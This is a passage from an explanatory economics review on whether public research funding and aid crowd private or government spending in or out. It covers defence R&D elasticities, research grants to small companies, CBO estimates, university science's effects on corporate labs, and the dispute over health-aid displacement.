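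An earlier cut of that kind had worse results. American military funding for universities had fallen by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhD students and produced less research. Some of the affected scientists became more likely to patent, as in Babina and colleagues' study, but science-based innovation appears to have declined across the technologies that had relied on their research.

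## Defence research and company research spending

Defence ministries pay companies as well as universities to do research. Using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* that this money crowds in companies' own research spending. When government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 per cent, companies in that industry increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. The evidence for crowding in is fairly good here, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The study's estimates imply between 64 cents and $6 of private money per public dollar, depending on the industry and country. Part of the extra spending may go on higher pay for scientists.

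### Defence budgets as an instrument

Governments may favour struggling industries or thriving ones, and either preference would bias a simple comparison of public and private research spending. Defence budgets avoid much of this problem because they depend more on wars, terrorist attacks and elections than on the prospects of any one industry. American defence research fell from over 0.8 per cent of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45 per cent in 2001, then rose again after the September 11 attacks. Germany kept shrinking its armed forces after the attacks, while Japan had already begun a surveillance satellite programme in response to North Korean missile tests.

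Moretti and colleagues used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. They estimated an equation of the form

ln(R) = α·ln(S) + controls

where R is the research that companies in an industry do and pay for themselves, S is the research that companies in the same industry did at government expense the year before, and α is the elasticity. The controls remove permanent differences between industries in each country, changes that affect an industry everywhere, and each country's long-run trend.

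The instrument for S is each country's total defence research budget multiplied by each industry's expected share of it. Only the United States and France had data on these shares, so Moretti and colleagues took a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the one whose patents were more like those of the country being studied. Suppose a country's defence research budget rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion and the expected share for aerospace is 40 per cent. Predicted funding for aerospace then rises from $400 million to $480 million, whether or not the government favoured its aerospace companies that year.

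The preferred elasticity is 0.518 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.92) in the August 2020 draft, which sets out the calculations in detail. It changes little when the United States (0.56) or France (0.54) is excluded, or with a control for research tax credits (0.48), but rises to 0.78 with more flexible national trends. The estimate in the first draft was 0.43, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank. Without the instrument, the elasticity is about 0.16. Moretti and colleagues suggest it is lower because governments tend to help industries whose research is falling behind, though errors in the data could also explain the gap. The instrument's F-statistic is between 10 and 15 in the main versions, just above the usual minimum.

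A weakness of the instrument is that it mostly compares whole countries with one another. The equation works in percentages, so a bigger defence budget raises predicted funding by about the same percentage in every industry. In the example above, if the expected share for textiles is 1 per cent, predicted funding for textiles rises from $10 million to $12 million, the same 20 per cent increase as for aerospace. When Moretti and colleagues tried to control for everything that happened in each country in each year, the instrument became too weak to use. The result therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else affecting company research changed alongside defence budgets. A right-wing government might, for example, raise defence spending and cut business taxes at the same time. Controls for business taxes and for the governing party's politics made little difference to the result.

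Expected military orders could also bias the estimate. After the September 11 attacks, an aircraft maker might have spent more on research because it expected to sell more military planes, even if it received no public research money. Moretti and colleagues added controls for other military spending, which barely changed the estimate, although fewer than half of the observations had the necessary data. If expected orders explained the result, private research should also be linked to the military's spending on wages and on goods other than research, but they found no such link. They say they cannot completely rule out this explanation.

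Moretti and colleagues followed 12,539 French companies between 1980 and 2015 and compared each with itself in other years. They based the instrument for each company's subsidies on defence subsidies to other companies in related lines of business. A 10 per cent rise in a company's subsidies led to 1.2 per cent more private research, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 per cent to a rise of 2.5 per cent. The effect on a whole industry could be larger if one company's subsidy leads its rivals to do more research too. The estimate across French industries was higher, at 3.5 per cent, but for defence subsidies alone the industry estimate was lower than the company one, so it is unclear from the French data whether rivals respond.

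### From an elasticity to dollars

The effect in dollars depends on both the elasticity of 0.518 and the ratio of private to public spending, so a public dollar does not necessarily bring in 52 cents.

The average French company in the data spent about €6 million of its own money on research and received €843,000 in subsidies. A 10 per cent rise in subsidies would be €84,300. With the company elasticity of 0.119, that would raise the company's own research spending by 1.19 per cent, or €71,400. This is about €0.85 of extra private money per extra euro of subsidy, a displacement rate of −0.85.

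American makers of aerospace products and parts received $4.31 billion of public research money in 2002 and spent $5.35 billion of their own on research. With the industry elasticity of 0.518, a 10 per cent rise in public money ($431 million) would have raised private research spending by 5.18 per cent ($277 million), or 64 cents for each extra public dollar.

The same elasticity gives a larger effect in dollars wherever public money is scarcer.

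| Setting | Private money per unit of public money | Elasticity | Extra private money per extra unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aerospace, 2002 | $1.24 | 0.518 | $0.64 |
| French companies, 1980–2015 | €7.12 | 0.119 | €0.85 |
| American economy, 2016 | $3.06 | 0.518 | $1.59 |
| Average across OECD industries | $11.58 | 0.518 | $6.00 |

The $6 figure is Moretti and colleagues' own conversion, and the ratio of 11.58 follows from it. The figure is a poor guide to the effect of an extra public dollar. In Japan and Switzerland, governments pay for less than 2 per cent of company research, so there is at least $49 of private money for each public dollar. An elasticity of 0.518 would then imply that an extra public dollar brings in over $25 of private research, which is hard to believe. The true elasticity is probably lower where public money is a tiny part of the total.

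The figure for the American economy counts $116 billion of public money, which includes research at universities and government laboratories. Moretti and colleagues use the same totals to compare grants with tax credits, but they estimated the elasticity only for public money that companies spend. Counting only that money would raise the ratio, and therefore the effect in dollars.

ITIF (2021) reported that every dollar of American defence research increases private research by almost 52 cents. This figure is an elasticity reported as an amount of money, which would be right only if private and public spending were equal. In 2019, ITIF used a lower elasticity of 0.43 to calculate that $70 billion of defence research in 2004 brought in about $71 billion of private research, or roughly a dollar for each dollar.

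The elasticity applies to increases in government-funded research at companies, not to increases in the defence research budget. Across the countries in the study, a 10 per cent rise in predicted defence funding was associated with a rise of only about 1 per cent in government-funded company research, which implies a rise of about 0.5 per cent in private research.

The difference matters in Moretti and colleagues' simulation of the years after September 11. American defence research rose from 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of GDP, but in the simulation total public and private research rose by only 0.06 per cent of GDP. Taken literally, this means that most of the defence money added nothing to total research. But the simulation assumes that a 52 per cent rise in defence research raised government-funded company research by 4.8 per cent, which is the average relationship across countries that mostly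 spend little on defence. In the United States, where defence makes up 57 per cent of government research, the rise in company research funded by government was probably much larger. Some of the defence money also went to government laboratories and universities, which the company data exclude.

### Effects abroad and on productivity

Government research in one country may lead companies elsewhere to do more research, because they learn from it, or less, because they give up trying to compete. To test this, Moretti and colleagues added other countries' public research in the same industry to their equation, giving more weight to similar or nearby countries. They measured similarity in five ways, and with four of these measures, more foreign public research was associated with more domestic private research. The elasticity was 0.15 when they weighted countries by similarity of income and 0.91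 when they weighted by similarity of patents.

Private research abroad, by contrast, made no clear difference on most measures, and was associated with less domestic research in countries with similar patents or a similar research intensity. Moretti and colleagues suggest that government-funded research may produce more knowledge spillovers because governments pay for more basic research or require companies to publish what they find.

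This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a country's own companies, because the study had no instrument for foreign research. Two countries with similar technology may both increase research in an industry because the same opportunity has appeared in both, even if neither learns from the other. The elasticity of 0.91 also seems high, since it is well above the 0.518 for a country's own public money, although it describes a rise in all the other countries at once.

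Companies might report more research spending because they are relabelling ordinary costs as research to qualify for subsidies. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If predicted defence research rises permanently by one percentage point of an industry's value added, productivity growth rises from about 0.98 to 1.06 per cent a year. This suggests that at least some of the research is real. In the French data, the instrument was far too weak to show whether research raises productivity.

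The gain for the whole economy is small. In the simulation, the increase in defence research spending after September 11 added 0.005 percentage points to annual American productivity growth, which averaged 0.4 per cent. This estimate may be too low because it covers only a few years and excludes benefits to other industries. It also excludes what the government could have done with the money instead.

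### More research or higher pay

Most research spending goes on pay, and training more scientists takes years. Austan Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that much of any increase in federal research money therefore ends up as higher salaries. Using data for 1968 to 1994 from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, he found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, each dollar of extra research in those estimates represents only 67 to 77 cents of actual research.

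Higher pay can even look like crowding in. Suppose companies spend $100 million on their own research staff, and government contracts elsewhere in the industry raise pay by 3 per cent. If the companies keep the same staff, their research spending rises to $103 million. The extra $3 million would appear as crowding in in a study of spending, although the companies are doing no more research.

Moretti and colleagues looked at the number of research workers and their average pay. Across the OECD, more public research money was associated with more research workers and higher pay, but the effect on the number of workers was larger. In France, the number of research workers rose roughly in proportion to research spending, and pay rose much less. This suggests that industries could find more researchers, perhaps from other industries or from abroad.

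That is only a partial answer to Goolsbee. The OECD comparison did not use the instrument, and adding it made the estimates too imprecise to be useful. The same happened with French companies. Only the comparison of French industries shows the same pattern with an instrument. Average pay can also hide a rise in the price of research, because an industry that hires many junior researchers can see its average fall even while everyone already working there gets a raise.

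Both studies could be right about the places and times they cover. An industry can recruit from neighbouring industries when its own funding grows, but not when funding grows in all of them at once. More specialised work has fewer people to recruit, so aeronautical engineering during a national arms build-up is close to the worst case for recruitment.

### Subsidies to single companies

Company-level data can show which companies received a subsidy, and some studies can compare them with companies that narrowly missed one. Scott Wallsten (2000) studied the American Small Business Innovation Research programme, which reserves part of federal agencies' research budgets for small companies. Bigger companies that already did more research won more grants, so a simple comparison would have made the programme look more effective than it was. To correct for this, Wallsten used the amount of money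 agencies had available for each company's kind of research as an instrument. The grants replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar, a displacement rate of about 1, and did not increase employment.

Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same programme at the Department of Energy. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital (money from investors who buy shares in young companies). It also increased patents and revenue. Larger, later-stage grants did little to attract investors.

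Wallsten measured how much companies spent on research from their own funds, while Howell measured whether outside investors joined in. Howell's result is a kind of crowding in, but it does not show how much private research spending each government dollar displaces. The companies in Wallsten's study were publicly traded and could raise money by selling shares, while many of Howell's applicants were start-ups with few other ways to raise money. Howell found larger effects among companies that were shorter of funds.

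Lack of finance matters because investors struggle to judge unfinished research and lenders can seize little if a project fails. Suppose a start-up has a good project that costs $1 million, but it has only $400,000 and no one will lend it the rest. With a grant of $600,000, it can start the project and spend its own $400,000, which it would otherwise have kept, so the displacement rate is −0.67. A large company with plenty of cash, such as a leading AI laboratory, would have paid for the same project anyway. Unless the grant makes another project worthwhile, the company can keep the $600,000, and the displacement rate is 1.

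Grants can also help by paying for evidence that investors need. Howell argues that companies used the money to build prototypes, which showed whether the technology worked. Winning a grant did not seem to impress investors in itself, whereas naming a well-known donor in the charity appeals raised more money.

A study of a Czech subsidy programme, which also compared companies on either side of a cutoff, found crowding in among small companies. In the French data, by contrast, companies smaller than the median for their industry seemed to increase their own research by less than larger ones did, but these estimates were imprecise and made without the instrument. The survey also mainly covers companies that do a lot of research, so its smaller companies may not be short of money.

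*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 52 studies of companies. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish striking results, it rejected crowding out but found no sign of substantial additional spending. The typical displacement rate is therefore close to zero.

The OECD results imply more private spending than that, and knowledge spillovers could explain part of the difference. If a subsidised company's discoveries lead its rivals to do more research, the industry gains, but comparing the company with its rivals understates the gain. Rising pay would bias the comparison the other way. If the subsidised company hires researchers away from its rivals, their research shrinks and the subsidy looks more effective than it was.

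### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

Predictions about the whole economy have to include the effects on rivals. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes such predictions for the United States Congress when Congress considers changes to spending. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain the CBO's current approach and estimate that one more federal dollar for non-defence research leads companies and state and local governments to spend 25 cents more on research, a displacement rate of −0.25. For infrastructure such as roads, the CBO estimates that state and local governments spend 15 cents less for each federal dollar, a rate of 0.15.

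The 25-cent estimate comes mainly from work by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who tracked the American economy after changes in research funding that had little to do with economic conditions. Campbell and colleagues used Fieldhouse and Mertens's data to estimate how much other funders' research spending changed in each of the following ten years, then added up the changes. This method avoids converting percentages to dollars and includes spending by companies that received no federal money. It does not separate extra research from higher pay, which is a concern because labour accounts for about 54 per cent of federal spending on non-defence research.

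They may have pushed the figure up by requiring the response of other funders to keep the same sign throughout the period and setting it to zero where it did not. If the original estimates were negative in some years, replacing them with zeros would make the total larger.

The United States has about three private research dollars for each public dollar, so 25 cents corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.08, which is below Moretti and colleagues' confidence interval. Some of the difference may be real, since a defence contract pays a company directly while much non-defence money goes to universities and government laboratories. Other studies that Campbell and colleagues review give higher figures than theirs. Diamond (1999) estimated that $1 million more federal spending on basic research led to about $700,000 more private spending. Blume-Kohout's 2023 study of medical research found that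 the response of other funders peaked at 0.7, compared with 0.2 in Fieldhouse and Mertens's work. Campbell and colleagues chose a figure near the bottom of this range because the others are hard to translate into a ten-year effect on the whole economy.

The choice affects the CBO's forecasts less than one might expect. Campbell and colleagues use the example of Congress spending an extra $30 billion a year on non-defence research, which would eventually lead other funders to add about $7.5 billion a year, or 25 cents per extra federal dollar. But one of their two methods takes the effect on productivity directly from Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose estimate already includes the benefits of any research that other funders added, so an error in the 25 cents would not change that productivity forecast.

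The 25-cent figure does not apply to defence, which received about half of the $179 billion that the federal government spent on research in 2024. When CBO published the first version of its analysis, it stated that it had not assessed the economic effects of changes in defence research (CBO 2025).

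## University science and corporate laboratories

Much of the federal money for non-defence research goes to universities, where it can still change how much companies spend on research. A company may do more research because professors have made a discovery it can build on, or less because a university start-up has already patented the product it was working on. Studies that count patents from all kinds of companies find that public research increases private innovation. But *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that established companies cut back their own research when universities patented more in their technologies. These companies did more research when universities trained more of the scientists they needed, and published papers alone made little difference.

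### Papers, people and inventions

Arora and colleagues treat papers, people and inventions as separate products of university science, because each should affect a company differently. Anyone can read a published paper, which may make it cheaper for a company to invent things itself. New PhD graduates make scientists easier and cheaper to hire, so a company should do more research. If a company licenses a university's patented invention, or buys the start-up that owns it, the company needs fewer inventions of its own, so its research is likely to fall, but its market value should rise. If a rival uses the invention to take the company's customers, the company's research is also likely to fall, and its market value should fall too.

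The study covers 3,372 publicly traded American companies from 1986 to 2015. It counts papers as relevant to a company if they are in fields where the company has published, and university patents as relevant if they are in classes where the company has patented. To judge the relevance of PhD graduates, it used software to compare the summary of each dissertation with the company's patents. The software matched Arifur Rahman's dissertation on computer chip wiring, for example, to patents held by the chipmaker Lattice, which hired Rahman soon afterwards.

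### An instrument from Congress

A promising technology can increase both university and company patents, so Arora and colleagues used the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that draft each federal agency's budget as an instrument. Research budgets tend to be larger when more of a subcommittee's members are Democrats, and smaller when the majority party holds more of the seats, perhaps because a narrow majority has to spend more to win support from the other side. Arora and colleagues used these two patterns to predict the research budgets of 12 large agencies and a group of smaller ones.

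They then linked the predicted budgets to companies. Suppose a change in the subcommittees raises the Energy Department's predicted research budget by $1 billion. The department funded 40 per cent of the science that university battery patents cite, but only 2 per cent of the science that university drug patents cite. Predicted funding rises by $400 million for a company that patents only batteries and by $20 million for one that patents only drugs. If the battery company's patents fall relative to the drug company's, the extra university inventions are a likely cause. The instrument for papers uses the fields in which each company publishes, and the instrument for doctorates uses the grants of each student's supervisor.

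These instruments predict university output well, with an F-statistic of 116 when all three are used together. But politics can affect companies in other ways, as expected military orders might in the defence study. For example, a Congress that spends more on energy research may also subsidise solar panels. Controlling for each company's own federal grants and contracts removes only part of this problem.

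The measure of doctorates has a different weakness. The software picks the 1,000 most similar dissertations for each patent, so a company with more patents is automatically assigned more relevant doctorates. Two other measures, which depend on the mix of a company's patents rather than their number, showed similar or larger effects.

### What established companies did

The main equation has the form

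ln(1 + Y) = α·ln(1 + X) + controls

where Y is a company's output, such as its patents in a year, X is the relevant university science up to the year or period before, and α is roughly an elasticity. In a simple regression, university patents went with slightly more company patents (α = 0.018). With the instruments, and with papers, doctorates and university patents all in the equation, α was −0.256 for university patents and 0.338 for doctorates. For papers it was 0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

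Arora and colleagues report the effect of increasing each product by one standard deviation, a very large change. For the average company, relevant university patents would nearly triple, from 266 to 778, and relevant doctorates would rise from about 6,400 to 16,100. Arora and colleagues calculated the effect of a very small increase and scaled it up linearly. But their equation uses logarithms, so each additional university patent has a smaller effect than the one before. Following the logarithmic curve gives effects about half to three-quarters as large as those reported, shown in the columns marked "curve".

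| Company outcome | University patents, as reported | University patents, curve | Doctorates, as reported | Doctorates, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | −25% | +53% | +38% |
| Publications | −33% | −17% | +22% | +15% |
| Eminent scientists employed | −8% | −4% | +9% | +5% |
| Research spending | −38% | −19% | +33% | +22% |

The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on patents. The effect of university patents on companies' research spending just misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, and it is smaller and less certain among companies that publish research. The effect of doctorates on spending is clearer. Training more scientists should also ease the problem Goolsbee identified, that research money ends up as higher pay. On these estimates, a funder worried about displacing corporate research would do better to pay for doctorates than for patentable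 inventions.

University patents also reduced companies' market value relative to their assets. If companies had mainly licensed the inventions, their value should have risen, so the patents seem to have helped rivals more.

*Management Science* has since published the study as *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*. The published abstract describes the same pattern but gives no percentages, so the figures of 51 and 53 per cent come from the 2023 draft. Its claim about papers is more cautious. They produce "little direct contemporaneous response on average", which leaves room for a slower effect.

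### Companies at the frontier

Companies at the technological frontier responded differently from the rest. Arora and colleagues defined the frontier each year as the tenth of companies with the most patents that combined types of technology in a new way. For the effect of university patents on company patents, α was about 0.02 at frontier companies and −0.22 at the rest. For the effect of doctorates, α was 0.39 at frontier companies and 0.26 at the rest.

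Frontier companies may need inventions so new that universities seldom have them. They also do more research than other companies, so they gain more when scientists become easier to hire. Or they may work in technologies where universities produce many scientists but few patents. The data also fit this explanation, since frontier companies had more relevant doctorates and fewer relevant university patents around them than other companies.

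The difference in patents partly follows from the definition of a frontier company, because a company that wins many patents in a year is more likely to have many novel ones. The results for publications are better evidence. University patents reduced publications by frontier companies less than half as much as they reduced publications by other companies.

Arora and colleagues see the same pattern in artificial intelligence and quantum computing, where companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM have continued to do their own research. Companies' share of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10 per cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016.

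### Health and energy research

Public research looks more helpful in studies that count patents from new companies as well as established ones. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines NIH grants and patents by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012. Scientific committees rank the grant applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its money runs out. Chance largely determines whether an application near the funding cutoff is funded.

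Azoulay and colleagues added up these lucky and unlucky results for each research area, defined as one scientific approach to one disease in one year. In their example, two areas each have five applications close to the line, each grant is worth $2 million, and the expected funding for each area is $5 million. If one area receives three grants and the other receives two, the first has a $1 million windfall and the second has a $1 million shortfall.

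With these windfalls as the instrument, an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents. Arora and colleagues cite a figure of 2.3, which matches an earlier draft by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015).

The estimate allows for crowding out because Azoulay and colleagues counted every private patent that cites research similar to the NIH-funded work, whether or not it cites that work itself. If the grants had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, the total would not have risen. Half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, so a study of a single disease would have missed them. But the study provides no displacement rate, because it measures patents rather than dollars. Companies might have produced more patents from the same research budgets because the NIH had paid for the early work.

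Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, found even wider benefits from the Energy Department's grants to small companies, the programme that Howell studied. Some states add their own money when a local company wins a grant, so some winners receive more for reasons unrelated to their technology. An earlier version of the study looked for other beneficiaries by matching the wording of the department's calls for proposals to classes of patents, according to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*. This method can detect benefits to companies that never cite the grant recipients.

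Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent a grant recipient produced, others produced three more, so a study of the recipients alone would count only one patent in four. About 60 per cent of the spillover patents were in the United States, and many were in quite different technologies. The result shows how far the benefits of publicly funded research can spread, but because the recipients were companies, it does not show that university research has the same effect.

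### Private spending across the economy

In April 2026, the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, released a discussion of whether public research draws in private investment. According to London Business School's *Who really drives innovation*, the discussion is based on *The Public Origins of American Innovation* by Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026).

Gazzani and colleagues sorted American patents from 1950 to 2015 by who funded the research and who owned the patent. Private organisations funded and owned about 97 per cent. Another 2 per cent had public funding but private owners, often universities, and the government funded and owned the remaining 1 per cent. They then tracked the economy after quarters with unexpectedly many patents of each kind. When those patents were publicly funded but privately owned, private research spending rose, and output and productivity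 peaked eight or nine years later.

These patents account for about 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity growth. London Business School's article describes this as 20 per cent of productivity growth itself, which is a much stronger claim.

Gazzani and colleagues estimate that a dollar of publicly funded research raises private research spending by 73 cents over eight years, compared with 35 cents for a dollar of privately funded research. The notes to the podcast, Phillips and Surico (2026), *The public origins of American innovation*, give the figure as "roughly another dollar" of private investment. The range of 49 to 98 cents in Gazzani and colleagues' study is a 68 per cent confidence interval. A 95 per cent interval would run from about 25 cents to $1.21, barely including the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 25 cents.

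The 73 cents also depends on a rough conversion from patents to dollars. Gazzani and colleagues divided all public research spending by the number of publicly funded patents, which gives $25.1 million per patent, compared with $820,000 for a private one. They assumed that each additional patent costs the average amount and that 15 years pass between the spending and the patent. The 73 cents is the average rise in private research spending over the eight years, not the total amount added, so it isn't strictly a displacement rate.

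A wave of scientific discoveries could also increase both publicly funded patents and private research. Gazzani and colleagues found similar results for output and productivity when they used changes in agencies' research budgets as instruments. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of the whole economy capture benefits anywhere in the country, but draw on only about 70 years of one country's history.

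### Start-ups, scientists and slow effects

University inventions can reduce research at established companies while increasing total research. If they led established companies to file 10 fewer patents and start-ups to file 15 more, for example, Azoulay and colleagues would count 5 more patents, while Arora and colleagues, who follow only listed companies, would count 10 fewer.

In Gazzani and colleagues' data, start-ups' patents are more strongly linked to later growth than established companies' patents, but only when the start-ups have public funding. In Babina's study, the university researchers who lost federal grants went on to found fewer companies.

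The training of scientists may also explain part of the difference. An NIH grant can pay for papers, students and inventions, so the 2.7 extra patents include the effects of all three. If companies benefit mainly by hiring scientists who trained on those grants, public research can increase private patents even though papers alone do little.

The studies also differ in how long they allow for an effect to appear. Arora and colleagues' main estimates relate a company's output to university science up to the previous year or period, whereas Azoulay and colleagues set no limit on the delay. But this difference may not explain the result for papers. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in a presentation also called *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, reported no response after three, five or ten years, even to Nobel-winning papers. These were simple regressions without the instrument,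 so they are not conclusive.

Differences between industries explain less than Arora and colleagues suggest. They write that university patents reduce corporate research everywhere except in the life sciences. Their estimates support this for companies' publications, where the effect in the life sciences is close to zero. For companies' patents, however, α in the life sciences is about −0.15, almost the same as in the comparison industries. The effect on patents nearly disappears in electronics instead. Azoulay and colleagues' result concerns patents in the life sciences, so differences between industries alone cannot reconcile it with Arora and colleagues' findings.

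### What remains in conflict

The effect on total private research is still uncertain. Arora and colleagues calculate that the growth in university patents and doctorates from 1986 to 2015 reduced established companies' patents by a net 1.5 per cent a year. They call this effect relatively small, but over the whole period it comes to more than 40 per cent of the average company's yearly patents. Companies with more than 1,000 employees account for about 80 per cent of business research spending. If these large companies cut their research by 5 per cent, smaller ones would have to increase theirs by 20 per cent to keep the total steady.

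Gazzani and colleagues nevertheless find that the total rises. Both results could be right if start-ups expanded substantially, or if established companies patented less without spending much less. The growth in university patenting also came partly from a 1980 law that let universities own inventions made with federal money. Universities may therefore have patented more of the research they were already doing, in which case we can infer little from the 1.5 per cent about the effect of an extra federal dollar.

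The disagreement about published knowledge is harder to resolve. Economists usually justify public funding of science by arguing that everyone can use a published idea at once. Myers and Lanahan's results fit that view, since companies working in distant technologies seem to benefit. Arora and colleagues conclude that an established company can rarely use an idea until someone turns it into an invention or the company hires a scientist who understands it. Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2026) judge in *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* that economists have shown that academic research matters on average, but know less about why it succeeds in some settings and fails in others.

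Arora and colleagues suspect that companies lost the ability to use published science when they withdrew from basic research. If so, the effect of university papers depends on how much research companies still do themselves. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) find that large companies' laboratories help turn science into products. They argue that leaving science to universities and its application to companies has worked in some sectors but "appears to have left a void in others".

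## When private or foreign money comes first: how governments respond

In most of the studies so far, a government spends first and donors or companies respond. Donors can also spend first, and when they pay for a clinic or a laboratory, the government may spend its own money on something else. Economists call this government free-riding. The most disputed estimates concern health aid. Governments that receive aid directly seem to cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of aid, but it is unclear how much of that cut the aid causes. Aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) is associated with higher government spending, although an NGO can still weaken a public service by hiring away its staff.

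### Why a government might cut back

Heutel, who found signs that government grants attract donations, also modelled how governments respond to donations. In this model, a government sets taxes to make its citizens as well off as possible overall, and spends the revenue on a cause they also give to. If one donor gives $100 more, the government can restore the outcome it had chosen by cutting her taxes and its spending on the cause by $100 each. The displacement rate is therefore 1, as in the neutrality result.

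No real government adjusts each donor's tax bill separately. Heutel used American charities' tax returns to test whether donations reduce government grants. The estimates suggested that they do, but were not statistically significant.

A foreign donor pays no tax in the country it helps, so its aid is new money for the government. A finance minister who treats a $10 million grant for hospitals as ordinary revenue will cut the government's own hospital spending to free up money for schools, roads and everything else. If the government was spending nothing on hospitals, there is nothing to cut, and the whole grant goes to hospitals.

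### Health aid

Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They took each government's total health spending, subtracted the aid that donors had paid to the government, and treated the remainder as the government's own spending. Their equation has the form

own health spending = β₁·(aid to government) + β₂·(aid to NGOs) + controls

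with all three amounts measured as shares of GDP. The controls include income per person, the size of the government, debt relief, HIV prevalence and the previous year's health spending. Lu and colleagues ran it on data from both the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table shows the change in a government's own health spending for each dollar of aid.

| Data | Aid to governments, first year | Aid to governments, eventually | Aid to NGOs, first year | Aid to NGOs, eventually |
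|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | −$0.46 | −$1.14 | +$0.69 | +$1.72 |
| IMF | −$0.43 | −$1.01 | +$0.58 | +$1.36 |

The larger figures are easier to understand as the eventual effect of a lasting rise in aid, although Lu and colleagues present them as a correction for bias. Budgets change slowly, and the WHO estimates imply that about 60 per cent of any change in spending carries over to the next year. A government that receives an extra dollar every year would therefore spend 46 cents less of its own money in the first year, 73 cents less in the second and 90 cents less in the third, with the reduction eventually approaching $1.14 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the $1.14 figure runs from about 61 cents to $1.67.

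Complete displacement would not be surprising. In the same equations, only 2 to 6 cents of each extra dollar of government spending went to health, so a government that treated health aid like any other revenue would displace 94 to 98 cents of each dollar of aid.

Displacement in this period mostly meant slower growth in health budgets. In eastern sub-Saharan Africa, the share of government spending that went to health fell by 12 per cent between 1999–2002 and 2003–06, according to the WHO data. Governments there still spent 22 per cent more of their own money on health, because their economies and total budgets had grown.

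The data are poor. The WHO had no usable figure for 44 per cent of the yearly records from low-income countries, and Lu and colleagues filled these gaps statistically. Where the WHO and the IMF both had figures, the two correlated at only 0.65. Lu and colleagues could trace only $5.7 billion of 2006's $19 billion in health aid to particular countries.

Subtracting aid from total spending can also make aid appear to displace government spending when it hasn't. Suppose donors report paying a government $10 million more, but only $5 million passes through the government's accounts. Its recorded health spending rises by $5 million. Subtracting the $10 million of aid then makes its own spending appear to fall by $5 million, although it has cut nothing. Conversely, if money recorded as aid to NGOs passes through the government's accounts, aid to NGOs would appear to raise government spending. Lu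 and colleagues chose their statistical method partly to deal with errors in the spending data, so their results depend heavily on whether it worked.

### The dispute over cause

Two criticisms followed in 2012, and only one still stands. The other was an essay Batniji and Bendavid published in May, which argued that a few unusual observations drove the result. They withdrew it the following month (Batniji and Bendavid 2012, *Retraction*). They had meant to compare each country with itself over time, but their published results came from a regression that did not. With the intended method, they found an effect about as large and as statistically significant as the original one.

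David Roodman questions whether health aid causes low government health spending, because governments that spend little on health may attract more aid. Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using earlier values of their variables as instruments. This method can produce a very large number of instruments, which makes the usual test of whether they are consistent with one another too lenient. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), Roodman describes making two unrelated corrections and then reducing the number of instruments. With fewer instruments, they began to fail the test, which suggests that the instruments had been invalid all along.

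Roodman accepts that aid and low government spending are correlated, but doubts that the study shows why. He also finds complete displacement hard to believe, since it would mean that PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, had not put any patients on treatment. This second argument is weaker, because a health ministry could lose money for district hospitals while donors paid for AIDS drugs. Total health spending would then stay the same even though more AIDS patients received treatment.

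Lu and Murray replied that the finding held up in newer data and in a wide range of models. This supports the correlation, which Roodman had not disputed. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, still called the evidence for displacement "compelling". More recently, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* again found that aid passing through government budgets was associated with lower government health spending, and also with slightly lower out-of-pocket spending by households.

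Other estimates are much smaller. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite a study by Farag and colleagues in which each dollar of health aid to low-income countries was associated with a 14-cent fall in government health spending. They also cite research on Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, where governments increased their own HIV spending as donors increased theirs. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are less likely to withdraw money when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something they already fund.

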